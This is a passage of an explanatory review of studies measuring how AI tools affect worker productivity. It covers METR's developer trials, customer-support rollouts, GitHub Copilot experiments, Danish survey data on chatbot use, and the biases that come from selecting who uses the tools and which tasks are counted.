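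The second trial covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. Pay fell from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
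| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. The sign is easy to miss. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged" in the second trial, although it had gone from 19% more time with AI to 18% less.

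The first two rows differ in more than the quality of the tools. Six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second row, and those who returned chose new tasks under different terms. One of the original developers answered METR's invitation to return with "I'm torn", because they wanted to help but really liked using AI. If the developers who gained most were also the most likely to stay away, the improvement for all 16 was larger than the table suggests.

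The estimated time saving is smaller for the new recruits than for the returning developers, even though the new recruits work on smaller and younger projects, where METR expected AI to help more. The intervals overlap so much that there may be no real difference. The two groups may also have been selected differently, since the returning developers already knew METR and the trial, while the new recruits had only the offer of $50 an hour.

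### Four ways to lose data

Some developers never joined the trials or didn't stay. According to METR (2026), a growing share said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks of their own choosing. That condition is more unpleasant for developers who expect more from AI, so the most optimistic are the first to refuse. The pay cut makes this worse, because the earlier rate of $150 an hour might have persuaded some of them. METR thinks rising expectations were the main cause of the refusals and the pay cut a contributing one, but both changed between the trials and the data can't separate their effects.

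Developers who did join could still withhold tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had withheld some because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save half the time on 30 of them and 5% on the other 70. The average saving is 18.5%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the 80 tasks left in the trial is only 10.6%.

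The coin toss also can't prevent bias that arises after a task is assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. For example, two tasks might each be forecast to take two hours but need ten by hand. The developer finishes the first with AI in eight hours, and it is recorded as a slow AI task. The second is assigned to be done without AI, and the developer gives up, so no time is recorded. The no-AI times then come only from tasks that went smoothly, which makes AI look slower than it is. Adjusting for forecasts can't fix this because both tasks had the same forecast. In the first trial, by contrast, developers failed to finish seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks, and the slowdown was 21% among those who finished everything.

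Developers' time also became hard to record. If a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent, does something else for 50 minutes while it works, and then spends 5 minutes checking the result, the task took either 10 minutes or an hour. Logging the full hour misses the time saved. Logging 10 minutes captures the developer's effort, as long as the interruptions don't slow the other task. METR had asked for active working time, but some developers said this was difficult to report when they were switching between jobs. It isn't obvious which way this problem biases the results, unlike refusals and withheld tasks.

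### Why a lower bound, and for what

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers, because the first three problems all remove cases that would have made AI look better. This argument holds only if developers who expect to gain more from AI actually do gain more, and the first trial provides some support for that. If so, the covariance between gain and participation is negative, as in the earlier example of enthusiasts who refused to join.

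This reading concerns the point estimates, however, and both intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%. The estimates are probably too low, but because their intervals include zero, they don't prove that AI saved time. METR believes that it did, partly because of conversations with participants. METR's summaries vary in confidence. The February update calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase since early 2025, while METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that they suggest "material acceleration". The direction of the bias makes the second statement plausible, but the trial alone does not establish it.

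The lower bound also applies to speed, not value. Some developers said that agents had shifted them towards tasks that suit AI. Someone who uses an agent to finish a 20-hour task in 2 hours has saved 18 hours only if they would otherwise have done the task by hand. If they would have skipped it, the gain is whatever the finished task is worth, which may be much less than 18 hours of a skilled programmer's time. Developers also reported differences in code quality and in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, which a comparison of times does not measure.

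It also does not extend to developers in general. The sample lacks the people who expect the most from AI, which may bring it closer to typical programmers in attitude. It is not typical in other respects, since these developers had a median of ten years' experience and were working on their own open-source projects. The missing heavy users are probably the most important people to include when estimating what AI does at a frontier AI company.

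### How much could the missing cases add?

METR published the data, and an independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), examined how the effect of AI varied. Pooling both groups of developers gave an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to finish at least an hour sooner with AI, and 5% on the rest. AI therefore again saved more time where developers expected it to, though the author had tried other ways of splitting the tasks and deliberately picked a cut-off that gave a large difference. In a model that allowed the effect to vary between developers, the largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%.

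The reanalysis then made a deliberately generous correction for the missing cases, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the best of those observed. For tasks, it averaged the overall 6% with 13%, which is 7 points higher because that was the gap between the two kinds of task. This gives 9.5%. For developers, it averaged the best individual's 25% with 32%, again 7 points higher, which gives 28.5%. The midpoint of these results is 19% in rounded figures, and the published estimate is 20%.

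This is a rough calculation without a margin of error, and the author warns that it cannot truly correct for selection. It combines a generous assumption about how much is missing with a cautious one about how much the missing tasks differ from the recorded ones. It shows that the recorded data vary too little to turn a 6% saving into a very large one, but it can't show what the missing tasks were like. If developers withheld every task on which AI would have saved 90% of the time, for example, Allcott's condition of overlap fails.

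METR is somewhat reassured that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. That limits the bias if the missing tasks are of ordinary length, but they may not be. A developer might have nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and one that takes 20. Suppose AI saves 6% on each of the nine and cuts the tenth to 2 hours. A trial that includes only the nine would find a saving of 6%. Over all ten, the total falls from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of half. METR's formula, which averages proportional changes and gives short and long tasks the same weight, would give about 25%. Leaving out a single task can therefore hide most of the gain, and the measured gain also depends on whether tasks are weighted equally or by hours.

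The missing tasks can raise the total saving only so far, though. If they made up half of all hours and AI cut the time they took to zero, the total saving would be 53%, or slightly more than double the speed. Respondents to a later METR survey (2026) gave a median estimate of a threefold increase in their own speed. They were different people using newer models, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but missing tasks on that scale could not account for the whole gap.

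METR has considered paying developers more, running shorter and more intensive trials, and randomizing AI access by developer rather than by task. The last option would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether they could use AI, but would probably lead more of them to refuse to join. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants did the same task and were randomly assigned only the AI model they used. No one had to work without AI, and no one could hold back a task, but the result depends on the task the researchers chose, as it did with the toy web server.

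## Company rollouts in customer support and software

When a company introduces an AI tool in stages, some staff get access months before others, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The company doesn't have to persuade anyone to give up AI, so these rollouts avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. But managers or staff usually decide who goes first, and the company still wanted the tool.

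### How a staggered rollout identifies an effect

Suppose a support agent resolves 2.0 customer problems an hour before getting an AI assistant and 2.5 afterwards. Over the same months, a colleague who is still waiting for access goes from 1.7 to 1.9. The agent with the assistant improved by 0.5 and the colleague by 0.2, so the estimated effect is 0.3 problems an hour. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Comparing only the final rates would give 0.6, which includes the 0.3 gap that existed before the agent got the assistant.

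With thousands of staff and many starting dates, the same comparison becomes a regression:

y_it = α_i + δ_t + β·A_it + ε_it.

Here y_it is the output of person i in month t, α_i is that person's usual level, δ_t is whatever affects everyone in that month, and A_it is 1 once the person has access and 0 before. β is the estimated effect, and ε_it is everything else.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, people who got it would have improved as much as those who hadn't got it yet. Analysts usually check whether the two groups' results followed similar trends beforehand. That check can't detect a change that starts on the same day as access, such as a manager giving the same person both the tool and easier cases.

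The regression can also use people who already have the tool as the comparison group for people who get it later. If the early group is still improving with practice, the regression subtracts that improvement from the later group's gain. Newer versions of the method avoid this by comparing new users only with people who don't yet have access.

Even when the method works, β is the average gain among people who received the tool. The method corrects for early users being better workers, but not for the possibility that the tool helps them more or less than it would help everyone else.

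### Five thousand support agents at one company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used this method at a large American firm that sells business software to small companies. The data covered 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. Of these, 1,636 gained access to an AI assistant, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, read each chat and suggested replies and technical documents, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

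Training and money limited how fast access spread. Agents had to take a three-hour online course before getting access, and only two employees of the AI supplier taught it. Enrolment stopped when the firm had used up its licences. Managers decided when each agent took the course, and avoided sending a whole team at once because customers would have had to wait. The average share of each team's agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

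The order was therefore partly arbitrary but not random. Before the assistant arrived, agents who eventually got it resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. With adjustments only for month and location, the assistant seemed to add 0.47 resolutions an hour, or 24%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents with their own earlier records and allowed for time in the job, the estimate fell to 0.30, or 15%, so differences between agents accounted for more than a third of the first estimate.

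Managers might still have chosen when particular agents got access. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues predicted each agent's access from the date the first member of their team got it, and estimated a larger effect, 0.55. The firm had also run a small randomised pilot. The researchers could not identify its control group, but relative to colleagues without access, the 22 treated agents gained about as much as agents did in the full rollout.

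Gains varied widely around the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. With the assistant, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the top fifth resolved no more than before. Gains also depended on experience, separately from skill. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. Among the most skilled agents, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly, perhaps because sending a passable suggestion was easier than writing a better reply.

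### What the tool passes on

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best agents. The supplier trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes and with whether the firm considered the agent a top performer. It can therefore learn things that good agents do but can't explain, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis. Its suggestions give weaker agents better methods than their own, but mostly repeat what the best agents already do.

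Several findings fit this explanation. After getting access, weaker agents changed their wording more than stronger ones did, and the two groups came to write more alike. This is only suggestive, since wording also depends on what customers ask. Agents who had used the assistant for a few months also kept part of their speed gain during outages, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. And the assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, 14% compared with about 10% on the most common ones. A typical agent has seen few of these rarer problems, but the training data contained enough of them for the assistant to learn from.

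By the same explanation, the result should carry over to workplaces that meet three conditions. The employer has a large record of past work and its outcomes, so that a model can distinguish good work from bad. Problems recur often enough for old solutions to fit. The best workers' advantage lies in something a written suggestion can convey. A suggestion can convey a well-chosen question, but not a surgeon's manual skill or a salesperson's contacts.

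To see similar gains, another firm would also need many new or struggling staff. Contact centres have unusually many beginners because, by industry estimates, 60% of agents leave each year. The study's estimates would predict no gain in resolutions at an otherwise identical firm where everyone had been in the job for over a year.

### Later trials in customer support

A randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, provided a test of that prediction (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). The trial ran in January and February 2024 with 5,940 support agents on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. The agents had all been in the job for less than a year, with an average of about four months. The 2,895 agents in the treatment group got an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

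Offering the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, compared with 8.5% at the software firm. The American result would suggest a large gain with so many beginners. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers returned with the same problem just as often.

Low take-up explains part of the difference. On an average day, treated agents used a suggestion in 29% of their chats, and 18% of the agents never used one. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant shortened chats by 4.1% and raised ratings by 0.18 points, about four times the effects of being offered it. These estimates compare using it in every chat with using it in none. Only 6% of treated agents used it in every chat, so few experienced a change of that size.

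The work was also different. Taobao chats lasted about 8 minutes, compared with about 40 at the software firm. At Taobao, a chatbot had already tried to solve each case before a human saw it, agents could search a library of standard replies and procedures, and platform rules limited what they could offer a customer. An assistant that spreads good practice probably adds less where the employer has already written much of it down, so inexperienced agents won't necessarily gain much from one.

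The two studies' findings are more similar on who benefits. Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the month before the trial. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth. It also made the top fifth's customers slightly more likely to come back with unsolved problems. Taobao agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly late in a conversation.

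However, some of the estimated 0.81-point gain may be ordinary recovery, since people selected for one bad month usually do better in the next without any help. Treated agents in the bottom fifth improved by 0.80 points between the two months, almost exactly the estimated effect. If both figures are right, equally low-rated agents without the assistant hardly recovered at all, which would be surprising. This comparison is rough because the two calculations weight agents differently.

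Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, studied another company, which switched on AI suggestions for different agents on different dates. According to Ni and colleagues' summary, agents replied faster and customers were warmer. Ni and colleagues also count the study among those in which less experienced or less skilled agents gained more. The benefit varied with the reason for the chat, and the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard singles out chats aimed at keeping a customer who might leave.

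In all these trials, the AI made suggestions to a human who ran the chat. Taobao also tested having an AI agent run the chat while a support worker supervised, in a 17-day experiment with 647 workers. According to the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, fewer than 10% of chats were eligible for the AI agent. A gain measured on the tasks a tool can handle has to be scaled down by those tasks' share of the job. For example, if the agent had halved the staff time on eligible chats, and those chats were of average length, the total saving would have been under 5%.

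### Three experiments with software developers

Companies have run similar trials on their own software developers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments with GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large unnamed electronics manufacturer in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, since published in *Management Science*. The companies ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and the developers kept doing their normal work. The main measure was completed pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before merging.

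Microsoft emailed a random half of its participants in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and only 8.5% signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks. Reminders the following February raised this to 42.5%. By April, so many developers in the control group were asking for Copilot that Microsoft ended the trial early. Accenture added a training session and asked managers to encourage use, and adoption passed 60% within a couple of months. The manufacturer gave everyone access over about six weeks, in random order. At each company, roughly 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot, even though it worked inside the software they already used.

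Because so many developers ignored the offer, Cui and colleagues estimated the local average treatment effect, the gain among developers who used Copilot because their company offered it. They gave more weight to periods when the treatment and control groups differed most in take-up. For comparison, they made a difference-in-differences estimate, which follows everyone who adopted Copilot, whether or not the random offer prompted them.

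| Company | Developers | Change in pull requests, from random offer | Standard error (points) | Change, from difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | 13 | +8% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | 19 | +53% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | 43 | +2% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | 10 | +6% |

The combined figure of 26% has a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. It is imprecise despite the sample of nearly 5,000 developers because they completed less than one pull request a week on average, and none in most weeks. The figure also depends mainly on results from Microsoft, which owns Copilot. Cui and colleagues weighted each estimate by its precision, which gives Microsoft 64% of the weight with under a third of the developers. The manufacturer has 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight, because its groups differed in access to Copilot for just a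 few weeks.

The table omits an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Records of who used Copilot in that trial are incomplete. Its estimated effect was a 39% drop in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including it would lower the combined estimate to 21%.

### The offer and the user

Companies gain much less per person offered Copilot than per person who uses it. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, before the control groups had access, the estimated increase in pull requests was 4.7% across everyone offered Copilot and 20% among those who used it. Both margins of error include zero.

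Cui and colleagues report separate results for the two firms in an appendix. Offering the tool raised pull requests by 3.9% at Microsoft and 9.4% at Accenture, but the estimated effects among users were 22% at Microsoft and 19% at Accenture. The order reverses because take-up differed. Dividing the offer effect by the user effect implies that the offer raised use by about 18 percentage points at Microsoft, averaged over the period, and by about 50 at Accenture. The 22% estimate therefore greatly overstates the gain a manager could expect from a single email offering the tool.

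The 3.9% might mislead a manager planning for the long run, since three quarters of Microsoft's treatment group had adopted Copilot by January 2024. But applying the user effect to a whole workforce assumes that the people who ignored the first email would gain as much as those who responded. Cui and colleagues give reasons why the resulting estimate could be too high or too low. Junior developers may be more likely to read such emails and may benefit more, but people who write little code may also have more time for them and would benefit less.

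In the last column of the table, difference-in-differences gives a much lower figure than the experiment at Microsoft and a much higher one at Accenture. Chance may explain part of the gap, given the standard errors, and the two methods also average over somewhat different users. Cui and colleagues suggest that selection into use differs between firms. Accenture's developers may have adopted Copilot to please their managers, while Microsoft's had more freedom to adopt it only if they expected it to help. An analyst with only the rollout data could not have known whether to adjust the estimate up or down, which matters for every rollout without random assignment.

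Data on experience are available only for Microsoft. Developers who had been there for less than the median time completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13% more among the rest. By job level, the estimated gains were 40% for junior staff and 7% for senior staff. Both differences resemble the pattern in customer support, but neither is statistically significant. The estimated gains showed no consistent trend with developers' previous output, at 15%, 53%, 31% and 18% from the least to the most productive quarter.

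### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used the Cursor editor and later Claude Code, with no limit on spending.

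The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He et al. therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption with other developers' output in the same months, and estimated that adoption multiplied output by about 1.5. Only about 12% of this increase came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. They put AI's effect on company output between 1.5 and 2.09 times, depending on how much of the company-wide increase was due to AI.

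When adoption is voluntary, the users are people who wanted the tool. An order like this also brings in many who might otherwise have waited. Here, 451 of the 564 developers with enough data (four fifths) adopted AI, so the average among users is affected much less by selection within the company. But an order can't ensure that people use the tool often or well. Light users gained nothing, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and the heaviest quarter roughly tripled their output.

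The order also weakens the comparison group. By early 2026 only 36 people were still working without AI. People who do so after their employer has told them to use it are unusual, so they may be a poor guide to how everyone else's output would have developed without AI. When He and colleagues compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, the estimated average effect of adoption fell from 42% in their simplest model to between 14% and 18%, and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

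An order also does not affect which company is studied, and that kind of selection misled Allcott's early energy trials. This company was keen on AI, paid for as much of it as developers wanted, and had a lot of new code. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank with decades-old software should expect a gain closer to 12%, and the slowdown METR found in mature projects suggests it could be even lower. He et al. say their estimates are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average.

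A target can also change what the measure means. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But AI can make code longer than it needs to be, and He and colleagues could not measure what the extra code achieved. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Reverted changes did not become more common, but a pull request checked only by a machine is not quite the same unit of output as one a colleague has read.

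### Skill at the job and skill with AI

Two traits of early adopters pull the measured gain in opposite directions. They are often good at their jobs, which leaves AI less to improve, and they are often good with AI, which lets them get more out of it. In the simplest model, a person's gain is

g = a − b·s + c·k,

where s is skill at the job, k is skill with AI, and b and c are positive. If early adopters exceed other people by Δs and Δk on average, their gain differs from other people's by c·Δk − b·Δs. The measured gain is too high for everyone else if this is positive and too low if it is negative.

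At the American software firm, access to the assistant probably depended more on job skill than on skill with AI. Managers gave it to agents who were already resolving about 18% more problems an hour than the others. Differences in skill with AI can't have mattered much, since hardly anyone had used such a tool in 2020 and everybody took the same short course. Strong agents gained least, so the 15% gain may understate what the remaining agents would have gained. Among agents with the assistant, those who followed its suggestions most closely gained about 25% and those who followed them least gained 10%, but the suggestions may simply have suited the close followers better.

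The premise that the keenest users are the best agents did not hold at Alibaba, where the bottom fifth of agents used the assistant in 39% of their chats and the top fifth in 18%. The agents with the most to gain used it most, so the average effect per user overstates what the others would gain from using it more. More use would probably have lowered the top fifth's ratings.

At Microsoft, adoption was also higher among the developers who gained more. By the end of the study, 82% of developers with shorter tenure had adopted Copilot, compared with 72% of the others. Being offered Copilot raised pull requests by 15% among the newer staff and appeared to lower them by 5% among the rest, a statistically significant difference. Copilot's first users therefore probably gained more than typical developers would, because they were newer to the company rather than more expert.

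The company with the order to double output is the clearest case of skilled early adopters, whose output before they used AI was nearly two standard deviations above other developers'. Yet gains were similar from ordinary engineers to the most senior ones, so b looks close to zero if seniority is a fair measure of skill. The larger gains went to people who used AI more heavily. That favours c, but productive developers also generate more AI use simply by writing more code. The same problem affects a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that He and colleagues cite. Engineers in that study completed about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, but those may just have been their busiest weeks of coding.

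The type of tool may explain why job skill mattered so much in 2020 and so little in 2026. An assistant that suggests the next reply is worth little to someone who already knows what to write. A coding agent carries out whole tasks, so its value depends more on how much work a person can hand over and check. The studies also differ in occupation, country and measure of output, and none tested this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the kind of early adopter whose results underestimated the gains for other staff in 2020 would lead to an overestimate today.

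## What happens to the gains when most workplaces use AI

Support agents and programmers spend much of their day on work that AI can speed up. Most employees don't, and some never use AI at all, so a large gain on one task becomes a much smaller gain for the whole workplace. Checking AI's output and waiting for colleagues reduce the gain further.

### From a task to a workplace

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each work 40 hours a week. Half of them use an AI assistant, which helps with 20% of their hours and saves 15% of the time on that work. The firm saves

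0.50 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.015,

or 1.5% of its hours. This comes to 600 hours a week, or 1.2 hours per user. The saving for the firm is a tenth of the saving on the task.

The 15% has to be net of the time people spend checking and correcting the AI's output. If a trial stops timing when the draft is finished, and checking uses up a third of the saving, the firm saves only 1% of its hours. If a colleague or customer does the checking, the user's time records won't show it.

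Multiplying averages also assumes that people who use AI for more of their work don't save a larger share of the time they spend on that work. Suppose half of the users apply AI to 35% of their hours and save 25% of that time, while the others apply it to 5% of their hours and save 5%. The averages are still 20% and 15%, but the firm now saves 2.25% of its hours. Lazer and colleagues found that gains are concentrated among a few heavy users, so multiplying averages can give too low a figure.

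Saving time with AI does not necessarily increase output. An employee can use the time for another task, for doing the same task better, or for a longer break. Finishing work faster also may not get it to the customer sooner. If an analyst finishes a report in four hours instead of five, but a manager approves reports only on Fridays, the client still gets it on Friday.

*What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a running review of the research, cites a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming in which American users of generative AI reported saving about 5% to 6% of their working hours. Averaged across all workers, including those who don't use AI, the saving was roughly 1.4%.

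### Danish workers and their pay

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied ordinary users in Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official pay records. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations to take part, including teachers, accountants, office clerks and software developers. They chose occupations in which chatbots should help with at least some of the work. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces responded. To check whether keen users were more likely to answer, they randomly varied the incentives for taking part, and found that people's willingness to respond did not affect the results.

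About 60% of respondents had used a chatbot for work, but only 16% did so daily. Users reported saving an average of 3% of their working hours, ranging from 0.7% among teachers to 6.1% among marketing staff. If non-users saved nothing, the average across all respondents was 1.8%.

These percentages depend heavily on how often people use the tools, so time saved per day of use is a poor guide to time saved over a working year. Humlum and Vestergaard asked how many minutes a chatbot saved on the days people used it, then adjusted for how often they used it. Someone who saves 15 to 60 minutes each day they use a chatbot counts as saving 7.8% of their hours if they use it daily, but only 1.6% if they use it once a week.

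Comparing changes in pay since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot use had no effect on earnings or recorded hours. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, though the estimates for single occupations are too imprecise to exclude moderate effects. They also found no effect among daily users or among people who reported saving more than an hour per day of use. Chatbot users did earn more than comparable people who neither used chatbots nor had an employer that encouraged them to, by about 9% if their own employer encouraged use and 4% if it didn't, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out.

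Finding no effect on pay does not rule out an effect on productivity. The researchers had company revenues only up to 2022, so they could not measure the workplaces' output. The study would probably have detected a pay increase if employers had passed on the full reported time saving of 3% as higher pay, but it would not have detected a gain that employers kept as profit, or better work that earned nobody a raise. In a summary of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard warn that surveys alone may overstate AI's reach, because reported time savings don't always change wages or employment.

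Among people who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks, about 30% on more of the same task, and fewer than 10% on breaks or leisure. These answers don't support Imas's suggestion, made when summarising an earlier version of the study, that workers may be taking the gains as leisure on the job. However, employees may be reluctant to admit this to a government statistics office.

Some of the saved time goes into work that AI creates. About 18% of users in workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 8% in workplaces without them. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure that AI use followed the rules. Chatbots also created work for people who had never used them, including 10% of non-user teachers, mostly because they had to deal with pupils' use of AI. Comparing users with non-users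 misses this extra work, and can even make AI look better because the work slows down the non-users.

Occupation was the only outcome in the official records that changed. Between the period before ChatGPT and December 2024, the amount users worked in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users' did. Earnings had grown 12 percentage points faster for users who switched occupations than for other Danish workers, but these users were too few to raise the average. Chatbots may help people enter new occupations, or newcomers may find chatbots more useful.

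### What employers can change

How much staff use chatbots depends strongly on their employer. In Danish workplaces that neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided a chatbot or training, 41% of staff had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers only encouraged use, the shares were 76% and 18%. Where they also provided a chatbot and training, the shares were 93% and 28%.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 70% of users saved some time in workplaces with no AI initiatives, compared with 79% in those that only encouraged use. If the keenest staff adopt first, we would expect the opposite, because encouragement should bring in people who gain less and so lower the average gain among users. Either encouragement made the tools more useful, or employers encouraged their use where they were already more useful.

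The researchers treat these differences as descriptive, but they tested some alternative explanations. A firm's age, size, productivity and ownership together explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. The results also held after the researchers adjusted for the detailed tasks people did. But managers may know things about their staff that aren't recorded in any register.

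Training alone was associated with much higher take-up, but only about 64% of users in those workplaces saved time. This may be because the courses focus on preventing misuse, or because they bring in people with less use for a chatbot. Despite these differences in use, total hours worked did not change in workplaces that encouraged chatbots relative to others, and the estimates rule out effects above 2%.

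### Copilot in 66 firms

An experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software, supports the idea that the employer matters. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 employees of 66 large firms for six months each between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of its four authors worked for Microsoft. Each firm recruited volunteers and gave licences to about half of them, chosen at random.

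Nine in ten people with a licence tried Copilot, but the average person used it in only 41% of weeks. Firm averages ranged from 6% of weeks to 75%. The firm a person worked for explained 26% of the variation in use, while their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12%. All 66 firms had wanted to be early adopters, so a firm's willingness to take part did not guarantee that its staff would use the tool.

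Giving people Copilot cut their time on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7. The saving is about 3% of a 40-hour week. Dillon and colleagues also estimated that Copilot saved 3.6 hours a week for people who used it in at least half of the weeks because they had been given it (the local average treatment effect). This estimate attributes the whole difference to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time.

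People replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same work faster. It is unclear what they did with the extra time. They had 1.4 more hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour, but this partly follows from spending less time on email. They did not complete significantly more documents overall, though regular users finished documents with several contributors about 25% faster.

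Dillon and colleagues found that time in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. Employees can reorganise their own inbox, but shortening a meeting takes everyone's agreement. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. There was no significant difference between people with more and fewer close colleagues who had it, but even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when everyone on a team has Copilot and the team can change how it works.

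Both the firms and the volunteers were selected. Dillon and colleagues note that firms may have picked people especially suited to being enthusiastic early adopters. If so, the 41% usage rate is higher than a general rollout would have produced at the time, although use could have grown later as the tools improved.

### From written code to released software

In software, researchers can count output at several stages between typing code and shipping a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses public records on more than 100,000 developers from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It compares each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because someone who appeared not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately.

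The study covered three kinds of tools: autocomplete tools, such as the original GitHub Copilot; supervised agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone and return a finished proposal. The table shows how much each kind of output had increased 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version made available to users.

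| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The paper's main result, that coding activity rose by up to 180% and releases by only 30%, comes from the last column. That column adds up estimates from people who adopted different tools in different years, so it does not describe any one group of developers.

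Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines output from the stage before with human work, such as reviewing code. If AI multiplies the output of the earlier stage by A and the amount of human work stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage increase in this stage's output when output from the earlier stage rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can replace human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so code and human work are poor substitutes and ρ is −3.

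With θ at 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%. After another such stage, the gain is 9%. Even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 26%, because nobody has more time to review it. But this ceiling depends on human work staying fixed. Developers can move time from writing to reviewing, or review less, as they did at the company with the order to double output.

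Bottlenecks may not account for the whole drop in the table. Part of the increase in lines may come from AI writing wordier code, which doesn't produce more software. The rows also cover different people, because the release estimates include only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample. Those developers may be more active than the rest, and AI raised commits less among active developers. Demirer and colleagues found the same decline across stages when they allowed for differences in earlier activity, so those differences probably aren't the main explanation.

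The percentages for commits are averages across developers, not increases in total output. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier commits gives an increase in total output of roughly 70%, about a third less than the published average of 109%, even before any code is reviewed.

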